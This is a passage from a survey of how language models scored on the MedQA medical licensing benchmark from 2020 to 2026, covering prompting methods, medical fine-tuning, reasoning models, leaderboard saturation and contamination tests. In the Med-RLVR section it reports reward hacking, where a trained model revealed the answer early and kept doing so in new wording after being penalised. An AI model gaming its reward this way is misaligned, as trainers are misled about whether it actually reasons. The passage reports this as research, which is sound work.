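The gain over Flan-PaLM was much better supported. Both models wrote out their reasoning and settled each question by a vote over 11 answers, and the score rose from 67.6% to 83.7%. That 16-point gain combines the effects of PaLM 2 and the medical training. The paper's main comparison can't separate them because it doesn't include PaLM 2 without the medical training.

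### Medprompt

In November 2023 the Microsoft group published *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (Nori, Lee and colleagues, 2023), which tested GPT-4 again with a much more elaborate prompting method called Medprompt. GPT-4 scored 90.2%, the first MedQA score above 90%. (OpenEvidence's earlier claim of more than 90% was for the official sample exam.) Its error rate was 9.8%, compared with 13.5% for Med-PaLM 2's best result, and it used 5 calls per question instead of 44.

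Medprompt begins with a one-time preparation step. A small OpenAI model turns each training question into a vector, a long list of numbers that is similar for questions with similar meanings. GPT-4 then writes out its reasoning for each question and chooses an answer. If the answer matches the key, the system stores the question, its vector and the reasoning; otherwise, it discards the question. This filter checks only the answer letter, so the system also stores faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer.

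When a test question arrives, the system computes its vector *v* and measures the distance to each stored vector *w*:

distance = 1 − ( *v* · *w* ) / ( |*v*| |*w*| )

The distance is 0 when two vectors point in the same direction and grows as the angle between them widens. The system puts the five nearest training questions into the prompt with their stored reasoning. For the man with pain on urination, these might be other cases of urinary or sexually transmitted infection. GPT-4 then reasons through the new question and picks an answer. The system does this five times, shuffling the answer options each time, and takes the most common answer.

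The team added these parts one at a time to see how much each contributed on MedQA.

| Change to the test setup | Points added |
|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | 2.2 |
| Written reasoning, in the examples and before each answer | 3.4 |
| Similar training questions as examples, instead of arbitrary ones | About 1 |
| Vote over five shuffled versions | 2.2 |
| 20 examples and 11 calls, instead of 5 and 5 | 0.4 |

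The third figure is an estimate from other results in the paper. GPT-4 scored 86.9% with fixed examples, its own reasoning and no vote. Adding the vote's 2.2 points would give 89.1%, which leaves about one point for choosing similar questions. The step in the last row raised the score to 90.6%. Nori and colleagues warn that the parts interact, so adding them in another order would give somewhat different numbers.

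Medprompt raised GPT-4's score by 8.8 points, or about 112 questions, over the plain five-example prompt of March, without further training. That is more than the 5.7 points that prompting added to Med-PaLM 2's score. Arguably, GPT-4 had the ability all along and the plain prompt understated it. If so, any comparison between two models depends on how hard the testers worked on each model's prompt.

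Written reasoning added 3.4 points with Medprompt but nothing in the March study, and the difference in prompts may explain why. The March prompt contained only a request to think step by step, while Medprompt included worked examples. GPT-4 scored 83.8% when the reasoning in those examples was what experts had written for Med-PaLM 2, and 86.9% when it was GPT-4's own. Nori and colleagues suggest that the longer, more finely divided steps in GPT-4's explanations may suit it better. Since the experts wrote theirs for a different model, the result doesn't show that GPT-4 explains medicine better than they do.

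### Why shuffling the options helps

Language models sometimes favour an option because of its position in the list. InstructGPT, an early case, tended to answer D, and GPT-4 had a milder form of this position bias. Taking a vote over shuffled options corrects it, as a small made-up example shows.

Take the chlamydia question again, and suppose a model gives each option points for how well it fits the case: 5 for chlamydia, 4 for tuberculosis, 2 for syphilis and 1 for lupus. It then adds 2 points to whatever stands in position D, and picks the highest total. Here are five shuffled versions of the question:

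| Version | A | B | C | D (+2) | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lupus, 1 | Chlamydia, 5 | Syphilis, 2 | Tuberculosis, 6 | Tuberculosis |
| 2 | Chlamydia, 5 | Tuberculosis, 4 | Lupus, 1 | Syphilis, 4 | Chlamydia |
| 3 | Tuberculosis, 4 | Syphilis, 2 | Chlamydia, 5 | Lupus, 3 | Chlamydia |
| 4 | Syphilis, 2 | Lupus, 1 | Tuberculosis, 4 | Chlamydia, 7 | Chlamydia |
| 5 | Chlamydia, 5 | Syphilis, 2 | Lupus, 1 | Tuberculosis, 6 | Tuberculosis |

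Chlamydia wins by three votes to two. If the test had printed the options in the order of version 1, the model would have got the question wrong, and asking it five times would have produced the same mistake each time. The votes have to be counted by disease, because the letters chosen were D, A, C, D and D, and D would have won.

In this example the model answers wrongly only when tuberculosis comes last, which happens in 25% of random orders. A vote over five random orders is wrong only if that happens at least three times, so voting lowers the chance of a mistake to about 10%.

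Shuffling the options and taking a vote doesn't help when the model is wrong about the medicine. If the points were swapped, so that tuberculosis got 5 and chlamydia 4, a single attempt would be right a quarter of the time, when chlamydia was listed last, and the vote would be right only about 10% of the time. Shuffling removes lucky answers as well as unlucky ones, so the result is closer to the model's real preference, which raises the score if the model is usually right.

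Medprompt's 2.2 points include both this effect and the ordinary benefit of voting, because the team added the two at once. Position bias also persisted after GPT-4. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) ran 61 models through a large set of medical tests in *Medmarks* and still found it, mainly in smaller models and in Grok 4.

### Questions held back from the prompt's designers

Nori and colleagues set aside a random 20% of each of their nine test sets before they began, to guard against overfitting their prompt to the test questions. They did not look at these "eyes-off" questions until the method was final. An overfitted prompt should have done worse on them than on the rest, but theirs did slightly better, averaging 91.3% on the eyes-off questions and 90.6% on the others. It scored higher on the eyes-off questions in six of the nine sets.

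The check is good evidence against large overfitting, but it could miss a small amount. A fifth of MedQA is about 255 questions, and a score of 90% on that many has a margin of error of almost 4 points. The check also can't detect contamination, because GPT-4's training data could have included the hidden questions just as easily as the visible ones. The team acknowledges that contamination remains a concern.

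They also tested the finished Medprompt method outside medicine, on exams in electrical engineering, machine learning, philosophy, accounting, law and psychology, and on two sets of nursing questions. It raised scores by an average of 7.3 points over a plain prompt without examples, compared with 7.1 points on the medical sets. The similar gains support their argument that Medprompt was not tailored to MedQA, and suggest that most of the gain came from general skill in answering multiple-choice questions.

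### Med-Gemini and web search

Google regained the lead in 2024. *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (Saab, Tu and colleagues, 2024) reported a score of 91.1% on MedQA for Med-Gemini, a family of medical models built on Google's Gemini. The version tested was based on Gemini 1.0 Ultra and combined further training with web search.

MedQA gives the correct letter for each training question but no explanation, so the team had the model write its own. The model followed five worked examples from experts and wrote two explanations for each question, one from memory and one using search results. The team deleted the explanations that led to a wrong answer, trained the model on the rest, and repeated the cycle until the results stopped improving. Medprompt had filtered GPT-4's reasoning in much the same way, but it added that reasoning to the prompt, whereas Google used it to train the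 model. The training mixture also included 260 long answers written by experts and 65 summaries of medical notes written by clinicians.

During the test, the system searched the web only when it was unsure. Each round had four steps:

1. The model answers the question several times, with reasoning.
2. The system measures how much the answers disagree. If they mostly agree, the majority answer is final.
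3. If they disagree too much, the model reads the conflicting answers and writes three search queries that might settle the matter.
4. The search results go into the prompt, and the next round begins.

The measure of disagreement is Shannon entropy. If *p*ᵢ is the share of answers that chose option *i*, then

*H* = − Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Ten identical answers give an entropy of 0, an even split between two options gives 1, and an even split among all four gives the maximum, 2. As with Flan-PaLM's votes, agreement was a rough guide to whether an answer was right. Because Med-Gemini reasons first and searches afterwards, it can look up diseases that the question doesn't name, which the word-matching search of 2020 could not do.

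Training Med-Gemini on explanations it had written itself added 3.2 points to its MedQA score. Four rounds of search then raised the score from 87.2% to 91.1%. Without search, Med-Gemini would have scored three points below Medprompt.

The model scored 91.1% with the help of search, whereas a candidate in the exam room cannot look anything up. MedQA's questions were also free to read on preparation websites, so a search could in principle return the test question along with its answer. Search helped outside MedQA too. On difficult diagnostic cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, where the model had to list ten possible diagnoses, search added 4 points to the share of lists that contained the right one, though those cases are also published.

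Saab and colleagues contrasted their "principled approach" with the "complex, specialized prompting" of Medprompt, whose developers had presented it as general-purpose. Their lead was 0.9 points, or about 12 questions, and only half a point over Medprompt's larger setting, which scored 90.6%. Both gaps are within the 1.6-point margin of error at this level. The team also had doctors recheck the test's answer key, and they found enough flawed questions to make a gap of this size even harder to interpret.

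### Medical training or general scale

The Microsoft group presented Medprompt as evidence that a general model can excel at medicine without special training. Google kept building medical versions of its models. The record scores don't show which approach was better, because the competing systems differed in base model, training and prompt.

GPT-4 scored 83.8% with the expert-written examples from Med-PaLM 2 and a single call per question. Med-PaLM 2, which had medical training and chose each answer by a vote over 11 attempts, scored 83.7%. So a general model could match a medical one with fewer calls per question. But GPT-4 may have been a stronger base model than PaLM 2, in which case the medical training could still have been worth several points.

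The two approaches were also more alike than they appeared, because both used exam questions with known answers. Google trained Med-PaLM 2 on MedQA's training questions, while Medprompt searched a store of solved training questions and put the closest matches in GPT-4's prompt.

A fair test of medical training compares the same base model with and without it. Google's models were not open to outsiders, but many medical versions existed of models that anyone could download. *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024) compared seven of these versions with the general models they came from. Developers had made most of these versions by continuing to train a general model on medical text, mainly research articles from PubMed.

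For each model and each test, the researchers tried 110 prompts, combining 11 formats with 10 sets of solved examples, and kept the one that did best on separate validation questions. They then counted a medical model as better only if its lead was larger than chance could explain.

With three solved examples in the prompt, the medical models beat their base models in 12.1% of the comparisons, tied in 49.8% and did worse in 38.2%. BioMistral-7B was the only one that won more often than it lost both with examples and without them, and its scores were low to begin with.

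The team then repeated the analysis the way developers often do it, choosing the prompt to suit the medical model, giving the same prompt to the base model, and counting any lead as a win. With the same models and tests, the medical models' share of wins on prompts without solved examples rose from 9.4% to 70.5%.

The prompts could differ in ways that look trivial. On one test, the medical model Clinical-Camel-70B did best with the word "Question" between asterisks and an equals sign after it. Its base model, Llama-2-70B, did best with three hash signs before the word and a colon after it. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, an extended study by Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2024), reports that when both models used Clinical-Camel's preferred prompt, Clinical-Camel won 54.5% of its comparisons and lost none. When each model used its own preferred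 prompt, Clinical-Camel won none and lost 36.4%.

The high share of losses may overstate how poorly the medical models did. The scoring marked unclear answers as wrong, and some of these models had trouble with the required format. When Jeong and colleagues instead took the answer letter the model rated most probable, losses fell from 38.2% to 14.7%. But wins did not increase, so the medical training still brought no general advantage. A likely reason is that the base models had already been trained on much of the same material, since common training collections include PubMed.

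These results cover models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and mostly test the effect of further training on medical text. Griot and colleagues' comparison of two small models had suggested that training on exam questions raises exam scores much more. In the extended study, the researchers also fine-tuned both models in each pair on the training questions for each test, much as Google had done with Med-PaLM 2. The medical versions then won 53.8% of the comparisons on medical knowledge and lost none, but the average gain was only 1.6 points. On questions about real clinical notes, 90.7% of the comparisons were ties. Earlier training on medical text seems to help a model slightly on exam questions and little on questions about patients' records.

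### Later evidence on medical models

Several groups have since reached similar conclusions. In *Biomedical Large Languages Models Seem not to be Superior to Generalist Models* (2024), Dorfner, Dada and colleagues report that biomedical models seemed no better than generalist ones on medical data that the models had not seen. *Baichuan-M1* (2025), from the developers of a Chinese medical model, reports that further training of an already well-trained model rarely improved its medical performance without making it worse at other things. It recommends training from scratch or concentrating on the later stages of training.

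The best opposing evidence comes from Warner and colleagues, who found that six newer medical models beat their general counterparts on nearly every test. One of them, Baichuan-M2, also outperformed much larger general models. Both findings can be true because Jeong and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024 that had mostly been trained on additional medical text, while Warner and colleagues credit the newer models' results to post-training, in which developers train a finished model on tasks and reward good answers. Warner's grading program also accepted correct answers in unexpected formats, which medical models produce more often. But Warner and colleagues did not tune a separate prompt for each model, so part of the earlier criticism could apply to their comparison too.

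The benefit of medical training may also depend on model size. *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (2026) compares Google's general Gemma 3 models with MedGemma, their medical versions. With 4 billion parameters, the medical version diagnosed better in most specialties. With 27 billion, it was better in some but had no advantage in nephrology, neurology or radiology. In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026), Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues trained eight Qwen models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, on German medical text and tracked their scores on German medical exam questions, including a translation of MedQA. But the clearest gains were in one of the smallest models and one of the largest. Accuracy still depended mainly on model size.

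The leading general models have stayed ahead of specialised medical models. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), a test built from recent medical cases, companies' general models did best and specialised medical models did worst, though the models also differed in size and age. Warner and colleagues found much in favour of medical training, but general models took the first seven places in their main ranking, and the best medical model, Baichuan-M3, came eighth.

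## Reasoning models and the saturation of MedQA, late 2024 to 2026

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a reasoning model, trained to reason at length before answering whether or not the prompt asked for it. Two months later, *From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024) reported that the model scored 96.0% on MedQA, about 5 points above Med-Gemini and 6 above Medprompt. By early 2026 about ten other models had similar scores on one public leaderboard, and the test no longer separated the best models.

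### Reasoning from training instead of prompts

Medprompt was applied to GPT-4 after the model's training was over. The testers supplied worked examples to make the model reason, and took a vote among its answers to reduce mistakes. A reasoning model learns to reason during training, mainly through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts a task many times, each attempt earns a reward, and training makes the well-rewarded attempts more likely. If correct final answers earn the reward, the kinds of reasoning that lead to them also become more common, and no expert has to write out a worked solution. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes o1's training as large-scale reinforcement learning that teaches the model to use its chain of thought productively.

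o1-preview writes its reasoning as extra tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) before the visible answer. OpenAI hides these tokens from users but charges for them at the same rate as the answer. Outside researchers therefore couldn't go through the reasoning for errors, as the medical expert on Liévin and colleagues' team had done with InstructGPT.

Comparing o1-preview with GPT-4 doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two models may differ in many other ways. The leaderboard run by Vals AI comes closer, since it lists nine models both with and without their reasoning mode. Eight of the nine scored higher with it on, and the median gain was 4.3 points. Five of the pairs show the range:

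| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 75.36% | 92.07% | +16.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite (September 2025) | 80.33% | 88.87% | +8.54 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 89.45% | 93.92% | +4.47 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93.16% | 95.88% | +2.72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (September 2025) | 91.43% | 91.17% | −0.26 |

Models that did badly without reasoning gained the most from it. Claude Opus 4.5 scored above 93% without reasoning, a level no system had reached before o1-preview, so models also improved in other ways after GPT-4.

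### What o1-preview still needed from Medprompt

Nori and colleagues tested which parts of Medprompt still helped o1-preview, a model that reasons without being prompted to. They ran each test three times because the model's answers vary from run to run.

Putting five solved examples in the prompt significantly lowered its MedQA score, and on other tests examples made little difference or lowered scores. A more detailed description of the task helped slightly. Only the vote raised scores on every test.

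The team could also change how long the model reasoned by changing the prompt. One prompt told it that the user was in an emergency and needed an answer as fast as possible, and another told it to take as much time as it needed. The second prompt produced many more reasoning tokens, and accuracy tended to rise with them. Two sentences of instruction could still influence the score, which had once required a store of thousands of solved questions.

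The 96.0% score probably comes from a vote over several runs. The paper's results table labels it "0 shot", which does not rule out a vote. The paper's cost analysis links a score of about 96% to a vote over five runs, and Microsoft's summary of the study, *Advances in run-time strategies for next-generation foundation models*, labels the score "0 shot ensemble". Medprompt also used five calls per question, so if the 96.0% comes from a five-run vote, comparing the two scores is quite fair.

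Each step up in accuracy multiplied the bill for the 1,273 questions by about ten:

| Setup | Approximate score | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with solved examples | 88% | $5 |
| GPT-4o with Medprompt | 92% | $50 |
| o1-preview, vote over five runs | 96% | $500 |

Four percentage points equal about 51 questions. The first 51 extra correct answers cost about 90 cents each, and the next 51 cost nearly $9 each. Medprompt therefore still made sense for someone using GPT-4o on a small budget. It no longer made sense with the older GPT-4 Turbo, for which Microsoft had designed it, because o1-preview was cheaper and more accurate.

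o1-preview's lead was smaller on other tests. On MMLU's clinical knowledge questions it scored 93.6%, below the 95.8% that GPT-4 had reached with Medprompt. On the official USMLE sample exam it beat GPT-4o by 1.8 points on Step 1, 3.4 on Step 2 and 3.3 on Step 3. On the official self-assessment for Step 3 it scored 80.7%, against 80.6% for GPT-4o and 81.3% for the original GPT-4. The paper doesn't explain why three generations of models got the same result there. A company that had chosen this set for its announcement would have had no progress to report.

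### A Japanese exam from after the training cutoff

MedQA had been public for four years by then, so its questions could have been in o1-preview's training data. To check this, Nori and colleagues built a new test from the Japanese national medical licensing exam of February 2024, held after the model's training data ended. They dropped questions with images or several correct answers, kept 275 with five options each, and left them in Japanese.

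o1-preview scored 98.2%. GPT-4o scored 92.7% with a plain prompt, as did GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt, and human candidates usually need about 80% to pass. In questions, o1-preview got 5 wrong and GPT-4o got 20 wrong. Its lead was larger on the long questions, most of which describe a patient, than on the short ones.

o1-preview led GPT-4o by 5.5 points on the Japanese exam and 11.6 on MedQA, but the Japanese exam was easier for every model and left less room for improvement. o1-preview made 74% fewer errors than GPT-4o on MedQA and 75% fewer on the Japanese exam. If memorised questions had produced most of its advantage on MedQA, that advantage should have shrunk on an exam it could not have seen. However, o1-preview made only 5 errors on the Japanese exam, so the second percentage is rough, and the comparison can't rule out that memorisation added a point or two to its MedQA score.

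### Training open models on exam questions

Other researchers soon tried reinforcement learning on medical exam questions, which suit the method because each has a recorded answer to check against. Their models are much weaker than o1-preview, but their papers describe the training in full and show whether it also helps beyond MedQA.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Med-RLVR*, used the simplest version. They took Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters and no instruction tuning, and trained it on MedQA's 10,178 training questions, in a version with more than four options. The model had to write its reasoning in one marked space and its answer in another. The reward followed three rules:

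- 1 point for the correct letter in the right format
- 0 for a wrong letter in the right format
- −1 for anything in the wrong format

The team trained the model by reinforcement learning, without giving it examples of medical reasoning. For comparison, they fine-tuned a second copy to produce the answer letter directly. The two copies scored about the same on MedQA's test questions, but the reinforcement-learning copy scored about 8 points higher on 818 health questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuned copy had picked up shortcuts that worked only on MedQA. But that copy had also learned to answer without reasoning, so some of the 8-point gap may come from reasoning itself rather than from learning it through reinforcement.

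From partway through training, the model often opened its "reasoning" by stating the correct letter and then justified the choice. When the team penalised this, the model still revealed the answer early, but in different wording. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means that a model earns the reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. The team hadn't seen this form of it reported in mathematics or programming, and thought the short list of answer options might be the cause. They also never saw the model stop to check its own work, as models trained on mathematics do.

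In *HuatuoGPT-o1, Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs*, Chen, Cai and colleagues in Shenzhen (2024) removed the answer options from exam questions to make guessing harder. They took 192,000 training questions from MedQA and MedMCQA and discarded those that were short, ambiguous or answered correctly by all of three small models. GPT-4o then rewrote the rest as open questions with a single correct answer. This left about 40,000 questions, which they used in two stages.

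In the first stage, GPT-4o attempted each question. If its answer was wrong, it had to try a new approach, return to an earlier step, check its work or correct it, until it reached the recorded answer or ran out of attempts. It then rewrote the search as one continuous line of thought, with words such as "hmm" and "wait" where the reasoning changed direction. The team fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 on about 20,000 of these rewritten searches. In the second stage, the fine-tuned model answered the remaining questions, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer matched the recorded one. A correct answer earned 1, an incorrect one 0.1, and an answer without prior reasoning 0.

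For the version with 8 billion parameters, the scores changed as follows. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | After the first stage | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 58.7% | 69.0% | 72.6% |
| MedMCQA | 56.0% | 57.9% | 60.4% |
| PubMedQA | 75.2% | 77.7% | 79.2% |
| MMLU-Pro, health | 52.7% | 53.5% | 58.7% |
| MMLU-Pro, biology | 64.6% | 66.1% | 68.2% |
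| GPQA, genetics | 33.8% | 41.2% | 48.8% |
| GPQA, molecular biology | 46.8% | 53.5% | 59.7% |

Every score rose, so the gains carried over, but unevenly. MedQA gained 13.9 points, MMLU-Pro's health questions 6.0 and MedMCQA only 4.4, even though MedMCQA had also supplied training questions. The two GPQA sets gained about as much as MedQA, but they are so small that the team averaged five runs. The first stage added 10.3 points on MedQA and less than 1 on the MMLU-Pro health questions, while reinforcement learning added more to the health questions than to MedQA. That agrees with Zhang and colleagues' result, but the pattern didn't hold in the 70-billion-parameter version, where reinforcement learning added 3.0 points on MedQA and 0.8 on the health questions.

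Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned the small model on the original multiple-choice questions and answers, without any reasoning. Its MedQA score rose by only 1.3 points, and its score on the medical parts of MMLU-Pro fell by 3.9. In this experiment, exam questions alone taught the model very little, and most of the benefit came from learning to reason through them. Some of that benefit came from GPT-4o, a much stronger model, which wrote the reasoning for the first stage. The training mixture also included 5,000 non-medical questions from MMLU-Pro, so that test was not entirely new to the model. All seven tests are multiple-choice, so they don't show how far the gains would extend to free-form medical questions.

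### The Vals AI leaderboard

Vals AI archived its MedQA leaderboard in April 2026 and stopped running the test on new models. The final top ten were:

| Rank | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | o1 | 96.52% |
| 2 | GPT 5.1 | 96.38% |
| 3 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 96.37% |
| 4 | GPT 5 | 96.32% |
| 5 | GPT 5.4 | 96.09% |
| 6 | o3 | 96.06% |
| 7 | GPT 5 Mini | 96.06% |
| 8 | Gemini 3 Pro | 96.03% |
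| 9 | o4 Mini | 96.02% |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.5, reasoning on | 95.88% |

First and tenth place in Vals AI's ranking are 0.64 points apart. Vals AI used its own sample of 2,000 questions rather than the standard test split. With that many questions, scores this high have a 95% margin of error of about 0.8 points either way. The interval around o1's score includes the scores of all the top eleven models.

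Vals AI's *o1* page gives a much smaller margin, 0.33 points, which would put fifth to tenth place outside the interval. The page doesn't explain the figure, but it equals the 95% margin for 12,000 answers, which would fit counting six versions of each question. According to an earlier edition of the leaderboard, Vals AI's *MedQA Benchmark*, the company asked GPT-4o to make five new versions of each question by adding racial stereotypes about Black, Hispanic, White, Asian or Indigenous patients without changing the correct answer. The published score covers all six versions. If Vals AI counted them as 12,000 separate questions when calculating the margin, it is too narrow, because a model that doesn't know a disease will tend to miss all six versions of the question about it.

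The model in first place, o1, dates from December 2024, and later models had moved well past it on Vals AI's other tests. On the same page, it ranks 48th of 95 on GPQA and 75th of 101 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. MedQA scores no longer reflected that progress. High scores were still getting cheaper, however. GPT 5 Mini scored less than half a point below o1 and cost one thirtieth as much per output token.

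Vals AI says it archived the test because of "almost all recently released models scoring over 95%". This overstates the result, since only 13 of the 95 models listed did so, and two fairly new models, GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 94.1% and 92.1%. The test still distinguishes strong models from weak ones, but it doesn't separate the top models, where the companies were competing.

Stanford AIMS also marks its 1,000-question version of MedQA as saturated. The EvalEval Coalition (2026), a group that studies AI testing, found high or very high saturation in 29 of the 60 text benchmarks it examined. Saturation is therefore common, but it is unusually easy to see in MedQA because the top-ranked model is so old.

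### Different scores for the same model

Vals AI scored o1-preview at 93.0%, 3 points below the result in the Microsoft study. One known cause is the altered questions in Vals AI's test, on which it called o1-preview's performance "lackluster". Most models did about as well on these as on the originals (o1 scored 96.9% on the originals and 96.5% overall). Vals AI didn't publish o1-preview's score on the original questions alone, so the size of the effect is unknown. The two tests also used different selections of questions, and Vals AI doesn't mention using a vote like the one that produced the 96%.

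The gap is much larger for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which scored 43.3% in Vals AI's test and 89.9% in Nananukul and Kejriwal's study of November 2026. Comparing the five models that appear in both lists would show whether results from the two setups usually differ this much.

| Model | Vals AI | Nananukul and Kejriwal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 91.36% | 90.57% | −0.79 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 82.88% | 85.31% | +2.43 |
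| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.61% | 67.48% | +4.87 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 82.23% | 88.77% | +6.54 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 43.30% | 89.87% | +46.57 |

For the other four models the gap is at most 6.5 points, so something specific to Maverick went wrong in one of the tests. The low score is more likely to be wrong, because on Vals AI's own leaderboard Maverick is 19 points below Llama 3.1 8B, an older and far smaller model from the same company.

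Vals AI's *Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout evaluated on all benchmarks!* (2025) ranked Maverick last of 32 models on MedQA but fifth of 27 on both GPQA and MMLU-Pro. The post listed MedQA among the private tests on which Meta's new models did poorly, although only the altered versions of its questions are private, and it did not explain the low score. Vals AI's *Llama 4 Maverick 17B 128E Instruct FP8* page shows that the company tested a compressed copy, which stores each number in 8 bits. Compression can make a model less accurate, but the same copy scored 79.4% on MMLU-Pro, so compression had not damaged the model in general. Vals AI reported that trouble with the answer format ruined Command R+'s score on the MedQA leaderboard, but it reported no similar problem for Maverick. The cause remains unknown, and Maverick's MedQA score of 43.3% was still on the leaderboard a year later.

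The smaller disagreements matter more in practice because they are harder to notice. Llama 3.1 8B scored 58.7% in Chen and colleagues' study, 62.6% at Vals AI and 67.5% in Nananukul and Kejriwal's study. It fails the 60% rule of thumb in the first and passes comfortably in the last. Chen and colleagues built HuatuoGPT-o1 on this model, and their training gained 14 points over the 58.7% in their own paper but only 5 over the 67.5%. Neither gain is certain, since the trained model might also have scored higher in the later setup, but testing conditions alone changed the base model's score by about 9 points.

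### Scores and error rates, 2020 to 2026

In the table below, "test split" means MedQA's standard set of 1,273 four-option questions. The two Vals AI scores cover its own sample of 2,000 questions and their altered versions, so they are not part of the same series.

| Date | Model | Setup | Questions | Score | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | BioBERT-large | Fine-tuning, textbook search | Test split | 36.7% | 63.3% |
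| Late 2022 | PubMedGPT | Fine-tuning | Test split | 50.3% | 49.7% |
| December 2022 | Flan-PaLM | Solved examples, vote over 11 answers | Test split | 67.6% | 32.4% |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | Five solved examples, one call | Test split | 81.4% | 18.6% |
| May 2023 | Med-PaLM 2 | Version fine-tuned on MedQA alone | Test split | 86.5% | 13.5% |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 with Medprompt | Similar solved examples, vote over five answers | Test split | 90.2% | 9.8% |
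| April 2024 | Med-Gemini | Medical training, web search | Test split | 91.1% | 8.9% |
| November 2024 | o1-preview | No examples, vote over five answers | Test split | 96.0% | 4.0% |
| Early 2025 | o1 | No examples or vote described | Vals AI sample | 96.5% | 3.5% |
| Early 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | No examples or vote described | Vals AI sample | 96.4% | 3.6% |
| September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen 3.7 Plus (tied) | Same prompt for every model, no vote | Test split | 94.7% | 5.3% |

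The score in the last row is 1.3 points below o1-preview's from two years earlier. The gap could be chance, and o1-preview probably benefited from a vote among several answers, so the lower score isn't evidence of decline.

Near the top of the scale, the error rate gives a better idea of progress than the score. If *e*₁ is the old error rate and *e*₂ the new one, the share of mistakes that a newer model avoids is

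( *e*₁ − *e*₂ ) / *e*₁

A 6-point gain from 90% to 96% cuts the error rate from 10% to 4%, so the newer model makes 60% fewer mistakes. On the test split, that means about 51 wrong answers instead of 127. Adding the same 6 points to BioBERT-large's score in 2020 would have removed less than a tenth of its mistakes.

The same arithmetic can make trivial differences look important. On the Vals AI leaderboard, o1's error rate was 3.48% and that of tenth-placed Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.12%, so o1 made 16% fewer mistakes, although chance alone could explain the gap. Some of the remaining "errors" also come from wrong answer keys.

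## Tests for contamination, 2023 to 2026

MedQA has long been free to read online, so developers very probably trained some later models on its questions. Since 2023, researchers have tried to find out how much this raises scores by asking models to complete or rebuild test questions from fragments, and by giving them exams written after their training ended.

### How test questions get into training data

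Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, describe several ways test questions can get into training data. A developer's web crawl can pick up a benchmark's own files, or blog posts and teaching materials that repeat its questions. Collections of questions and answers for fine-tuning can contain test questions, and a developer can also add them on purpose to get a better score. They also searched the web for 513 questions from MMLU, a general test, to see how exposed it was. For 13.8% of the questions, including 5 of the 9 on anatomy, the top five results contained the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences.

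Medical question sets also overlap with one another. *MedPsy* (2026), which presents a family of small medical models, reports that some of MedQA's training questions also appear in MedXpertQA's test set. A developer who trains a model on one test's training questions, as the rules allow, can therefore contaminate its results on another. In this case, removing the overlapping questions barely changed any model's score.

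*An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes web pages that give a test question with its answer from pages that give only the question. Pages with the answer are the greater risk, and exam preparation websites normally give the answer and an explanation.

Only the developers of closed models can search the training data, because they don't publish it. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI estimated from a sample of 1,000 questions that about 0.6% of MMLU was in GPT-4's training data. It also found that the data included 3 of the 45 multiple-choice questions from a US school calculus exam. GPT-4 got one of those three right, and 57% of the other 42. Three questions are too few to show much, but they illustrate that a model doesn't necessarily remember what it was trained on.

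Searches for exact matches can miss reworded test questions, so finding few matches doesn't prove that a test is uncontaminated. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) reports that models trained on rephrased test questions reached GPT-4's level on MMLU, on a programming test and on a mathematics test.

The effect of exposure on the score can also change during training. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026), researchers trained small models on test questions in mathematics and programming. Scores jumped right after exposure, then fell back to the level of models that had never seen the questions. Later fine-tuning on similar tasks restored the advantage, which exceeded 2% in almost every case. Even a complete list of the MedQA questions in a model's training data would therefore not show how many points they added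 to its score.

### Completing a half-shown question

When Nori and colleagues tested GPT-4 in 2023, they also looked for memorised text. They cut each question in half, gave GPT-4 the first half and had it write the rest. They then compared its version with the original:

similarity = 1 − *d* / *d*ₘₐₓ

Here *d* is the number of single characters one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other, and *d*ₘₐₓ is the largest possible value of *d*. A similarity of at least 0.95 counted as a near-exact match, so if the missing half was 400 characters long, GPT-4 could get at most 20 of them wrong.

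GPT-4 did not reach 50% similarity on any of the official USMLE questions. On SQuAD 2.0, a public set of reading-comprehension questions, it reproduced 17% of the questions with 99% similarity. The method can therefore detect memorised text when there is plenty of it, but Nori and colleagues stress that they don't know how much it misses. A model could have memorised that the man with pain on urination had chlamydia without being able to reproduce other details in the question, such as his trip to Cancún and his mother's arthritis.

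They reported this result for the official questions but not for MedQA, whose questions had been much more widely available. They thought GPT-4 was unlikely to have trained on the official questions because those were behind a paywall. Only the self-assessment questions were, and the sample questions were free to download. GPT-4 scored about the same on both sets, so there is no sign that it gained from the free ones, although the sets may differ in difficulty.

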